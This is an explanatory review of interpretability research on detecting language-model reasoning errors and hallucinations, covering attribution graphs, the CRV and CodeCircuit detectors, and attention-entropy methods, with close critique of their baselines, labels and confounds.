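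The method then freezes the attention pattern and the scaling of the residual stream at the values they had for this text. This makes each feature's input a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, define the contribution of feature i to a later feature j as

w_ij = a_i × (v_jᵀ J_ij v_i)

Here a_i is the activity of feature i, v_i is the direction it writes to the residual stream, J_ij describes how the frozen network carries that direction forward, and v_j is the direction feature j responds to. If feature i has an activity of 3 and each unit of activity raises feature j's input by 0.2, the edge between them has a weight of 0.6.

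Transcoders are imperfect, so the graph also contains error nodes, which hold the difference between the real MLP's output and the transcoder's. The method traces contributions from the most likely next tokens back to the text. It then keeps only the nodes and edges that account for most of the influence on the output, for example 80%. Researchers describe the remaining graph with a fixed list of numbers, including density, which is the share of possible connections that exist. A graph with five nodes has 20 possible directed connections, so if it has six edges, its density is 0.3.

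An attribution graph is still an approximation. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) used graphs of a related type to predict how 4,893 interventions would change the gap between two logits. The standard graph's average error was 0.146, compared with 0.237 for predicting no change. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are little more than single MLP units, and builds graphs directly from those units, which would save researchers from having to train transcoders.

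### Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) used attribution graphs to build an error detector called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a fairly small language model from Meta, solve three kinds of problem step by step: Boolean expressions such as "True and (False or True)", arithmetic expressions, and grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset.

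They trained a transcoder with 131,072 features for each layer, allowing at most 128 to be active per token. For each step of a solution, they built a graph at the step's last token and computed three groups of features:

- global statistics, which include the number of nodes, the probability of the most likely next token and the entropy of the output
- node statistics, such as how active and influential the transcoder features are and which layers they are in
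- topology, such as density, path lengths and how much influence flows through a few hubs

An ensemble of decision trees then learned to predict from these features whether the step was wrong. The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong steps. A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations without a graph.

| Method | Boolean | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
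| MSP | 0.588 | 0.619 | 0.549 |
| Energy | 0.511 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.536 | 0.544 | 0.560 |
| CRV | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |
| CRV, graph from before the step | 0.687 | 0.860 | 0.703 |
| Share of steps that are wrong | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |

CRV beat every baseline, including several not shown here, on all three tasks. But even on arithmetic, catching 95% of the wrong steps meant flagging 37.1% of the correct ones. At those rates, in 10,000 steps with 120 errors, it would catch 114 errors and raise about 3,700 false alarms. To catch the same share of wrong steps on word problems, it would have to flag 79.6% of the correct ones.

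The last CRV row uses a graph from the end of the previous step, before the model has written the step in question. On word problems, this graph worked as well as one from after the step. It can't contain traces of a mistake the model hasn't made yet, so CRV may be recognising situations in which a mistake is likely rather than a faulty calculation. On arithmetic, the later graph was clearly better, so it may contain evidence of the mistake itself.

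### How much the graph adds to the output

Some of CRV's features, including the top probability and the entropy, come from the output rather than the graph. Zhao and colleagues removed one group of features at a time on the arithmetic task. AUROC fell from 0.925 to 0.896 without the global statistics, to 0.883 without the node statistics, and to 0.909 without the topology.

CRV's lead over energy therefore doesn't depend on the output probabilities it receives. It doesn't depend much on the graph's topology either. But the groups may overlap, and if they do, removing one would understate that group's value.

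The ablation measures what the output adds to the graph. Measuring the graph's contribution beyond the output, which a user would want to know, would require a classifier trained on output statistics alone for comparison. CRV learned from about 124,000 labelled arithmetic steps, while each output baseline was a single score with no training on errors. Training alone can make a large difference, as it did in Ye and Durrett's paraphrase test.

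The output baselines also used only the last token of each step. In one mistake, Llama wrote "7 * 14 = 98" when it should have added first. The choice to multiply came at the start of the step, and by the last token the model may have been quite confident about how to continue. The lowest token probability anywhere in the step would be a more demanding baseline.

Another possible shortcut is the length of the text. Every token activates its own transcoder features, so the number of active features grows with the length of the solution. Longer problems are also harder: Llama correctly answered 94.8% of arithmetic problems with three operators, but only 52.8% of those with ten. CRV kept its lead when Zhao and colleagues tested problems with five, seven and ten operators separately, so problem size can't explain the whole result.

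A step's position within the solution might still explain some of CRV's performance. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) built graphs from the written steps instead of the model's internals. Relative position accounted for 54.9% of feature importance in correct solutions and 22.8% in incorrect ones. A baseline given only each step's position and length would show how much of CRV's performance those two features explain.

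### Rare errors and uncertain labels

The Boolean result is based on very few errors. Zhao and colleagues tested CRV on a fifth of the 126,624 Boolean steps, which would include about 50 wrong ones, so the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.04. CRV's lead of 0.17 over MSP is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The result also depended heavily on the classifier, since a random forest trained on the same graph features reached an AUROC of only 0.617.

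The dataset contains few errors partly because of how Zhao and colleagues labelled it. After each step, they asked Llama to write out the remaining expression, and they counted the step as wrong if the expression's value had changed from the right one. A Boolean expression can only be true or false, so a wrong simplification can easily keep the right value by chance. They also had a larger language model check each step, and they kept only the steps on which both checks agreed.

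At the accuracies Zhao and colleagues report, Llama would have given about 3,900 wrong answers to the 30,000 Boolean problems with five or more operators, but the dataset contains only about 250 wrong Boolean steps. CRV's result therefore applies only to the small share of mistakes that both checks caught. Those mistakes may be easier to detect than the rest.

The larger model was the only judge for the word problems. When people checked its labels on the other two tasks, they agreed with it on 84.1% of steps, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement.

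The word-problem labels also don't fit Llama's accuracy well. Llama answered 75.8% of the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set correctly, which leaves about 320 wrong answers. The dataset contains about 577 steps labeled wrong. If Zhao and colleagues discarded everything after the first mistake, as they describe, each solution has at most one such step, so at least 250 solutions have a step labeled wrong but a right answer. Llama may have recovered from some of these mistakes, and the judge may have mislabeled other steps.

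### Transfer between tasks

CRV needs labelled errors from the task it will be used on. The table gives its AUROC for each combination of training and test data.

| Training data | Boolean | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| Word problems | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |
| Best baseline, no training on errors | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |

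In six tests on a task it had not been trained on, CRV beat the best baseline only once, when it was trained on arithmetic and tested on Boolean expressions. Two of the six AUROCs were below 0.5, which means the classifier ranked wrong steps as slightly safer than correct ones. Training on arithmetic expressions did not help even with word problems, which mostly require arithmetic. Training on all three tasks together recovered most of the performance, but that isn't possible for a kind of problem that has no labelled errors.

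### The weak hidden-state baseline

The near-chance results for hidden-state probes are surprising because CRV computes its graph features from the same internal numbers, so the information must have been there in some form. Zhao and colleagues tried every layer, and on two of the three tasks the probes worked best on the token embeddings, which represent the words before any layer has processed them. This suggests that the probes failed to learn, perhaps because errors were rare or because averaging over all the tokens in a step hid the useful ones.

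Probes have done much better in other studies. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes on a model's final layers detected arithmetic errors with 80% to 90% accuracy, and that probes trained only on simple arithmetic reached up to 85% on GSM8K problems. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026), a detector that uses hidden states found wrong steps with an AUROC of 0.910 on ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions.

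A mistake may be predictable from the first step of reasoning. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on that step's hidden state predicted whether the solution would fail with an AUROC of 0.787 (95% interval 0.634 to 0.840), although the test had only 89 solutions. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) also predicts whether a step is correct, using sparse features without building a graph. Its accuracy exceeds that of always guessing the more common label by at least 10%.

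These studies used different models and data, so their results can't be compared directly with CRV's. But they show that a good probe could be a much stronger baseline than the ones CRV beat.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measures how much hidden states add to a baseline built from the output. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, hidden states raised AUROC by 0.0016 for a Qwen model and 0.0040 for a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.0289 and 0.0596. The database task left little room for improvement because the identifiers alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) also compares its classifier with the strongest baseline that uses no hidden states. CRV needs the same kind of comparison, and no independent group seems to have published a replication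 yet.

### Correcting a mistake by suppressing one feature

Unlike most probes, a graph lets a researcher trace a warning back to a particular feature and change it. Zhao and colleagues did this for the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). Llama correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14, but multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7, and ended with 105. CRV flagged the multiplication step.

In the graph, a feature associated with multiplication was unusually active in the last layer. Zhao and colleagues ran the model again up to that point and set the feature to zero. Llama then added 7 to get 21, multiplied by 7 and got the right answer, 147. In a second example, they strengthened a multiplication feature instead. Llama had treated the minus sign in −(5 + (4 × 9)) as a subtraction from −1, which gave −42. After the change, it multiplied 41 by −1 and got −41.

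Zhao and colleagues conclude that the patterns CRV detects help cause the errors. Their examples show that these features affect which operation Llama chooses. But a feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the next-token logits, so suppressing it may do little more than make the word "multiply" less likely. Two selected examples also can't show how often such a repair works, or how often it would spoil a correct solution. Zhao and colleagues call the repair a proof of concept.

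CRV also takes orders of magnitude more computation than output scores or probes. Zhao and colleagues trained its transcoders on 32 high-end graphics processors, and each solution step needs its own graph. They present CRV as a tool for studying models rather than a practical monitor, and tested it on only one model.

### Graphs for answers based on retrieved documents

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied attribution graphs to Llama 3 8B Instruct as it answered questions using retrieved passages. They used three sets of questions, including HotpotQA, that require facts from several passages. For each set, they made graphs for 500 correct and 500 wrong answers, as judged by another language model, and combined each token's transcoder features.

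Graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections than graphs for wrong answers, which were more fragmented and depended more on a single hub. Guo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model combined evidence in several stages when it was right and matched the question to the passages superficially when it was wrong.

Some of these measures also depend on graph size. If every node has five outgoing edges, a graph of 100 nodes has a density of 0.051 and one of 200 nodes has a density of 0.025. A longer answer could therefore look less connected even if each token used as much evidence. Comparing correct and wrong answers of the same length would rule out this effect.

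Guo and colleagues then trained a graph classifier and compared it with the model's own judgement. They asked the model whether its answer was correct and took its judgement to be "correct" if "Yes" was more probable than "No". Averaged over the three sets, the graph classifier improved accuracy by 11.53%.

The 11.53% improvement may be relative. Guo and colleagues describe a rise from 56.5% to 61.6% in a later experiment as 9%, although it is 5.1 percentage points. If the self-judgement were 60% accurate, a relative gain of 11.53% would be 6.9 points.

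The self-judgement is also a weak baseline because it has a fixed threshold and no training. Suppose the log probability of "Yes" exceeds that of "No" by 3 and 2 for two correct answers, and by 1 and 0.5 for two wrong ones. The baseline calls all four answers correct, so its accuracy is 50%, even though the gap is larger for both correct answers than for either wrong one. A few labelled answers would be enough to move the threshold to 1.5 and classify all four correctly. The graph classifier had 500 labelled answers from each set for training and validation, while the baseline had none. Comparing AUROC would have avoided the threshold problem, and combining the self-judgement with the graph classifier would have shown what the graph adds.

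In the later experiment, Guo and colleagues strengthened attention among the question's tokens in the early layers, halved early attention to the retrieved passages, and strengthened the question's influence on the answer in later layers. These changes raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on 667 questions with both useful and distracting passages, or about 34 more correct answers. They seem to have used the same 667 questions to discover the pattern and to test the changes, so the gain might be smaller on new questions.

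*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses similar graphs for a model that answers questions about images. It reports average differences in graph structure between 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers, but a difference in averages doesn't show how reliably a graph would identify an individual hallucination.

### Graphs for computer code

CodeCircuit, a system by He and colleagues, applies CRV's approach to each line of a program. They had Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, solve beginner-level programming tasks in Python, Java and C++. The table gives AUROCs for finding wrong lines.

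| Method | Python | Java | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 0.514 | 0.575 | 0.591 |
| CodeCircuit, trained on the same language | 0.799 | 0.681 | 0.722 |
| CodeCircuit, trained on the better of the other two | 0.554 | 0.622 | 0.593 |

CodeCircuit also uses the error nodes as a warning sign. It adds up the absolute influence of the error nodes and divides the sum by that of the transcoder features. A high ratio means that the transcoders miss much of the computation, which could happen when the model handles unusual code.

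The baselines are again weak. MSP and perplexity had AUROCs within 0.0001 of each other in all three languages, as expected if both rank lines by the probability of one token. The baselines included no trained hidden-state probe or trained classifier of output statistics.

When CodeCircuit was trained on one programming language and tested on another, its AUROC on Python fell from 0.799 to 0.554, and its lead over the best baseline on C++ was only 0.003. He and colleagues still describe the transfer between languages as robust because CodeCircuit always beat MSP.

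The labels came from another language model, GPT-4o, rather than from running the programs, so CodeCircuit learned to predict GPT-4o's label for each line. It also isn't an independent replication of CRV, since Zheng Zhao, the first author of the CRV study, co-wrote the CodeCircuit paper.

### Failures without a distinctive pattern

Other attribution studies have found less difference between success and failure, or no clear pattern among failures. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes on standard tests of instruction-following, mathematics, coding and the use of software tools. They looked for the first wrong token in each answer and a replacement that would have led to a correct answer. They found a suitable pair of tokens in only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the test. For these pairs, they traced the gap between the two tokens'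 logits back through the model, using a method that doesn't need transcoders.

One study analysed how attribution built up from layer to layer in 57 failures, and made attribution graphs for the 23 that an ordinary input heatmap hadn't explained. Grouping these 23 by how attribution grew gave three clusters, one with only three cases. Grouping them by where the attribution came from gave clusters that agreed with the first set no better than chance (adjusted Rand index −0.004, where 1 means identical groups). The graphs left many of the mathematical mistakes unexplained. In one, the model wrote 1.40 instead of 1.41 for 1.0175²⁰, and the graph didn't show where the calculation went wrong.

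This doesn't directly contradict CRV, because Tan and colleagues compared failures with each other rather than with correct answers. A detector could work without distinct types of failure if correct answers had a pattern of their own. Zhao and colleagues saw something like this when they plotted their features in two dimensions. Wrong steps lay within the range of correct ones, but some correct steps lay in an area with no wrong ones. CRV may therefore be better at identifying some correct steps than at identifying wrong ones.

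Tan and colleagues also masked the input tokens with the highest attributions. In all 60 failures they tested, masking an average of 1.7 tokens was enough to stop the model from predicting the wrong token. But masking can also change correct predictions, as it often did in the image study by Jha and colleagues, so using masking to detect errors would require measuring how often that happens.

Aswal and Hudelot (2026) compared successes with failures in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*. A diffusion language model starts with hidden tokens and fills them in over many rounds, instead of generating text from left to right. Their model had 355 million parameters and answered logic questions such as whether Bob is an A or a B, given a list of facts. Some facts formed a chain leading to the right answer, and the rest were distractors.

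For each token i in the facts, they computed d_i, its attribution towards the right answer minus its attribution towards the wrong one. They then measured the share of positive support that came from the correct chain:

precision = Σ max(d_i, 0) over the chain / Σ max(d_i, 0) over all facts

If the chain contains 40% of the fact tokens but receives 55% of the positive support, its precision is 0.15 above chance. Precision averaged 0.150 above chance for 286 right answers and 0.138 for 69 wrong ones. As a detector of wrong answers, this measure would have an AUROC of 0.524 (p = 0.53). Total attribution strength didn't separate the two groups significantly either.

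Even when the model chose the wrong answer, its evidence for the right answer came from the right facts, so reliance on distractors doesn't explain the failures. The chest X-ray networks' heatmaps similarly fell on the chest for both correct and wrong flags. With only 69 failures, the AUROC could be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.60, and the result comes from one small model on artificial questions. The measure also covers only attribution to input tokens, so it doesn't test the internal features that contributed most to CRV.

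## Attention entropy and hallucinated answers

Building an attribution graph takes far more computation than generating the answer it describes. Attention weights require much less, because a language model already computes them for every token it processes. Several groups have used these weights to detect hallucinations, which are fluent statements that the facts or the supplied evidence don't support. Most of these detectors measure how widely the model spreads its attention.

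### Attention weights and their entropy

Each layer of a language model contains many attention heads. When the model processes a token, each head gives every token it can see a weight p_j. The weights sum to one, and the head's output is

o = Σ_j p_j v_j

where v_j is a list of numbers, the value vector, that the head computes from token j. Attention entropy is

H = −Σ_j p_j log₂ p_j

This is the formula for saliency entropy, with attention weights in place of attribution shares.

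A vision-language model, which takes an image as well as text, cuts the image into patches and treats each patch as a token. To measure how attention spreads over the image alone, researchers usually rescale the attention weights on the patches to sum to one.

Averaging attention over heads before computing the entropy can give a different result from averaging afterward. If one head puts all its weight on one patch and a second head on another, each has an entropy of 0, but their average map has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy of an averaged map therefore also rises when focused heads attend to different patches.

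An attention weight determines how much of a value vector the head passes on, but not how large that vector is or whether it favours the answer, so it isn't an attribution. A weight of 0.8 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a weight of 0.1 on one of length 5 contributes 0.5. Models often put large weights on a token, called an attention sink, that has little to do with the answer. Attention weights are also the same for every possible next word, whereas an attribution explains one particular score.

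These detectors are based on the hypothesis that a grounded answer draws on a few relevant places, while an invented one has no such place and draws weakly on many. Yap and colleagues similarly expected saliency maps to scatter on attacked images. But a correct answer may need facts from several passages, and in the attribution graphs that Guo and colleagues made for retrieval questions, wrong answers depended more on a single hub than correct ones did.

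### Answers with and without an evidence passage

In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (June 2026), Aiersilan tested attention entropy on three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. All three were quantized, meaning their weights were stored with fewer bits (here four) to save memory. Each dataset supplied up to 400 true and false answers in total, which the models read instead of writing their own. Aiersilan computed the entropy of each head's attention at the last token of the answer, averaged it over the heads, and reported the best of three layers.

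The comparison method was a hidden-state probe, here a linear classifier trained on one layer's activations at the same token. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the three models.

| Dataset | Evidence passage | Attention entropy | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Yes | 0.866–0.941 | 0.997–0.998 |
| TruthfulQA | No | 0.489–0.603 | 0.904–0.915 |
| FEVER | No | 0.580–0.686 | 0.921–0.960 |
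| Simple facts | No | 0.639–0.774 | 0.998–1.000 |

Attention entropy worked well only on HaluEval, where a passage containing the evidence precedes the question. The first layer worked best there on all three models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, entropy performed about as well as guessing, while the probe reached 0.914 on Llama.

Aiersilan's explanation is that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. This would also account for the failures. Without a passage, the model relies on knowledge stored in its weights, so even when the answer is true, the text has no supporting words for attention to concentrate on. The signal would then indicate whether an answer matches the supplied evidence rather than whether it is true.

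Aiersilan also tested methods that sample several new answers and measure their agreement, and none scored above 0.541. These methods were unlikely to do well in this design because the true and false answers share a question, and a score that depends only on the question can't separate them. The study has no token-probability baseline, although the natural confidence score would have been the probability the model assigns to each supplied answer.

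### How the dataset could produce the high score

The first layer is a surprising place to find evidence of grounding, because before that layer a token's vector represents only the token itself. The last token's attention can therefore depend on which token it is, its position and the tokens before it, but not on what the passage means. A head could still find a repeated word, so entropy might fall when an answer copies a name from the passage, which would be a crude form of grounding. But entropy could also differ because correct answers end in a name and invented ones end in a full stop.

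HaluEval's true and false answers differ in form. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found that a control based only on the text of the answers had an AUROC of 0.98 there, higher than attention entropy achieved on any of Aiersilan's models. The problem also appears in other datasets. On HaluBench, another set of questions, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, found that a classifier given only the words of the answer reached 0.84 before they filtered the data. In a set of 15,443 pairs of answers about financial filings, *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) found that hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple rules based on length often matched or beat elaborate hallucination detectors on three other sets of questions.

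Aiersilan doesn't control for length or wording, so we can't tell whether attention entropy detected missing evidence or the style of the invented answers. A better test would compare answers of the same length that end in the same kind of token. *The First Token Knows* (2026) runs a simpler check, measuring how a confidence score correlates with answer length. When it controls for whether the answer was right, the correlation shrinks to between −0.02 and −0.04 on one dataset but stays as strong as −0.18 on another.

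Hidden-state probes can exploit the same differences in wording. A probe built by Hussain and Kantarcioglu scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. Unlike Aiersilan's prompts, their original prompts contained both the true and the false answer, so the size of the drop may not apply to Aiersilan's results.

The TruthfulQA result is also uncertain. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested Llama 3.1 8B on the same dataset with the same four-bit compression, and a similar probe scored 0.656 instead of 0.914, though the prompts again differed. Aiersilan reports the best of 33 layers on a test set of about 80 answers. This gives a standard error of about 0.03 and favours layers that scored well by chance, but these effects are too small to explain the whole gap. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also found that probes on a larger Llama model scored 0.91 on one set of questions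 with evidence and about 0.47 on another. A hidden-state probe is therefore hard to beat on some datasets but useless as a baseline on others.

### Attention spread over an image

Vision-language models are a natural place to test the hypothesis because the image always supplies evidence. In most of these studies, a model describes photographs from COCO, a large set of images with labelled objects, and the task is to detect the objects it invents.

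Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, averaged the heads' attention maps and found higher entropy for invented objects than for real ones. They did not rescale the patch weights, so their measure also grows with the total attention on the image. This probably doesn't explain the difference, because the model tended to attend less to the image for invented objects, which would lower the measure.

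Two of their other findings are reasons for caution. Disagreement between attention heads rose with the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, so attention entropy may partly duplicate confidence. Attention to the image also faded as captions grew longer, and invented objects appeared mostly towards the end, so an attention score might detect errors partly because it tracks how late a word comes in the caption.

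Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, built a detector from a more elaborate measure of spread. In each layer, they average the heads and keep the 10% of patches with the most attention. They group neighbouring patches and discard very small groups, which are often attention sinks. If m is the attention in the remaining groups and Ĥ is the entropy of the attention outside the top 10%, scaled from 0 to 1, then

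dispersion = (1 − m) × Ĥ

Dispersion is 0.32 when m = 0.6 and Ĥ = 0.8. It is 0.72 when m = 0.2 and Ĥ = 0.9, and this higher value suggests that the model invented an object.

A classifier trained on the dispersion in every layer had AUROCs of 0.86, 0.93 and 0.90 on three models. MetaToken, an older detector that combines token probabilities, output entropy and attention, had 0.72, 0.77 and 0.72. But some of the baselines may have been poorly tuned. One of them, the total attention on the image in the middle layers, scored 0.75 and 0.68 on the first two models in the main comparison but 0.85 and 0.88 in a later test. In that test, adding dispersion to this total raised AUROC by 0.039, 0.013 and 0.018.

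Entropy over patches can be high even when a model attends to only one object. If it attends evenly to a sofa that covers 100 patches, for example, the entropy is 6.6 bits. To try to fix this, Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, use a separate network to label the regions of the image, add up the attention on each type of object, and compute the entropy over types. The sofa then gives an entropy of 0. Their final score is the total attention on the image multiplied by one minus this entropy, with the entropy scaled to between 0 and 1. It needs no training on labelled errors.

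On 1,000 photographs, the score reached 0.766 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.757 on the 13B version. Total image attention, the best of the other methods, reached 0.749 and 0.747. Song and colleagues also report clear gains over MSP, output entropy, the logit margin and energy. But attention entropy seems to add only 0.01 to 0.02 over total attention, and they give no confidence intervals.

### A separate entropy for each head

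In *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared the main kinds of score on the same data. Their detector measures how each head divides its attention among the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's own earlier words. They then use logistic regression to look for departures from each head's usual division. They also tested attention entropy, H, by replacing these shares with the divergence between each head's attention and a uniform distribution, which equals log n − H for n tokens.

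The table gives AUROCs averaged over six vision-language models. POPE and AMBER contain yes/no questions about images, while M-HalDetect and COCO contain captions. The hidden-state probe uses the last layer.

| Score | POPE | AMBER | M-HalDetect | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Output entropy | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
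| Attention entropy of each head | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Attention shares of each head | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Attention entropy did much better than either output score and about as well as the hidden-state probe, with its clearest lead on M-HalDetect. Attention shares did even better. The output scores were close to guessing on captions, perhaps because many objects could correctly come next in a caption, so a low probability for "chair" doesn't suggest that there is no chair. Confidence can work better on questions with one answer. In *The Illusion of Progress*, a score based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.789 for Llama's answers to trivia questions.

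The comparison gives the attention detectors the same advantage that the tests of CRV gave attribution graphs. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the entropy detector is trained on labelled hallucinations to weight 1,024 attention heads, while each output score is a single number.

These results also don't support the rule that scattered attention means a hallucinated answer. Wang and colleagues found that heads within one model could relate to hallucination in opposite ways, and that the direction of the relationship for image attention reversed between POPE and COCO. The detectors worked because they learned a separate weight for each head. When Wang and colleagues instead averaged the attention shares within each layer, AUROC on COCO captions fell from about 0.93 to 0.83 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

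Wang and colleagues also checked whether position in the caption could explain the pattern. They matched each invented object with a real one at a similar position and measured how each head's attention differed between the two. The pattern of differences was still similar in separate halves of the data.

### Adding attention to confidence

Most of these studies compare attention with confidence, or add one attention measure to another. Volodichev and colleagues come closest to measuring what attention adds to confidence. They gave Qwen3 models of four sizes a context, a question and an existing answer, then trained classifiers to predict whether the context supported the answer. One classifier used nine statistics of the model's next-token probabilities, and another used those nine plus seven attention statistics from heads that attend to earlier text.

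The table gives F1, here the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over the four model sizes.

| Information used | RAGTruth | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Output probabilities | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Output probabilities and attention | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hidden states | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Hidden states and attention | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

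Adding attention to the output probabilities raised F1 in all 12 combinations of dataset and model size, but the gain was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, where it averaged 0.10. Attention alone did just as well on RAGTruth as the two combined. On the other two datasets, the average gain was 0.01 to 0.02. Hidden states were a stronger baseline than output probabilities, and adding the seven attention statistics to them helped significantly for two of the four model sizes on RAGTruth.

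None of these studies measures the gain from adding attention entropy alone to the answering model's own confidence. Volodichev and colleagues took output probabilities from the model reading the answer, which could be less informative than the confidence of the model that wrote it. They also considered several kinds of attention statistic, including entropy, the largest weight and the share of attention on the prompt, and don't report how much entropy adds by itself. Wang and colleagues measured both attention entropy and token probability on the same words, but didn't combine them.
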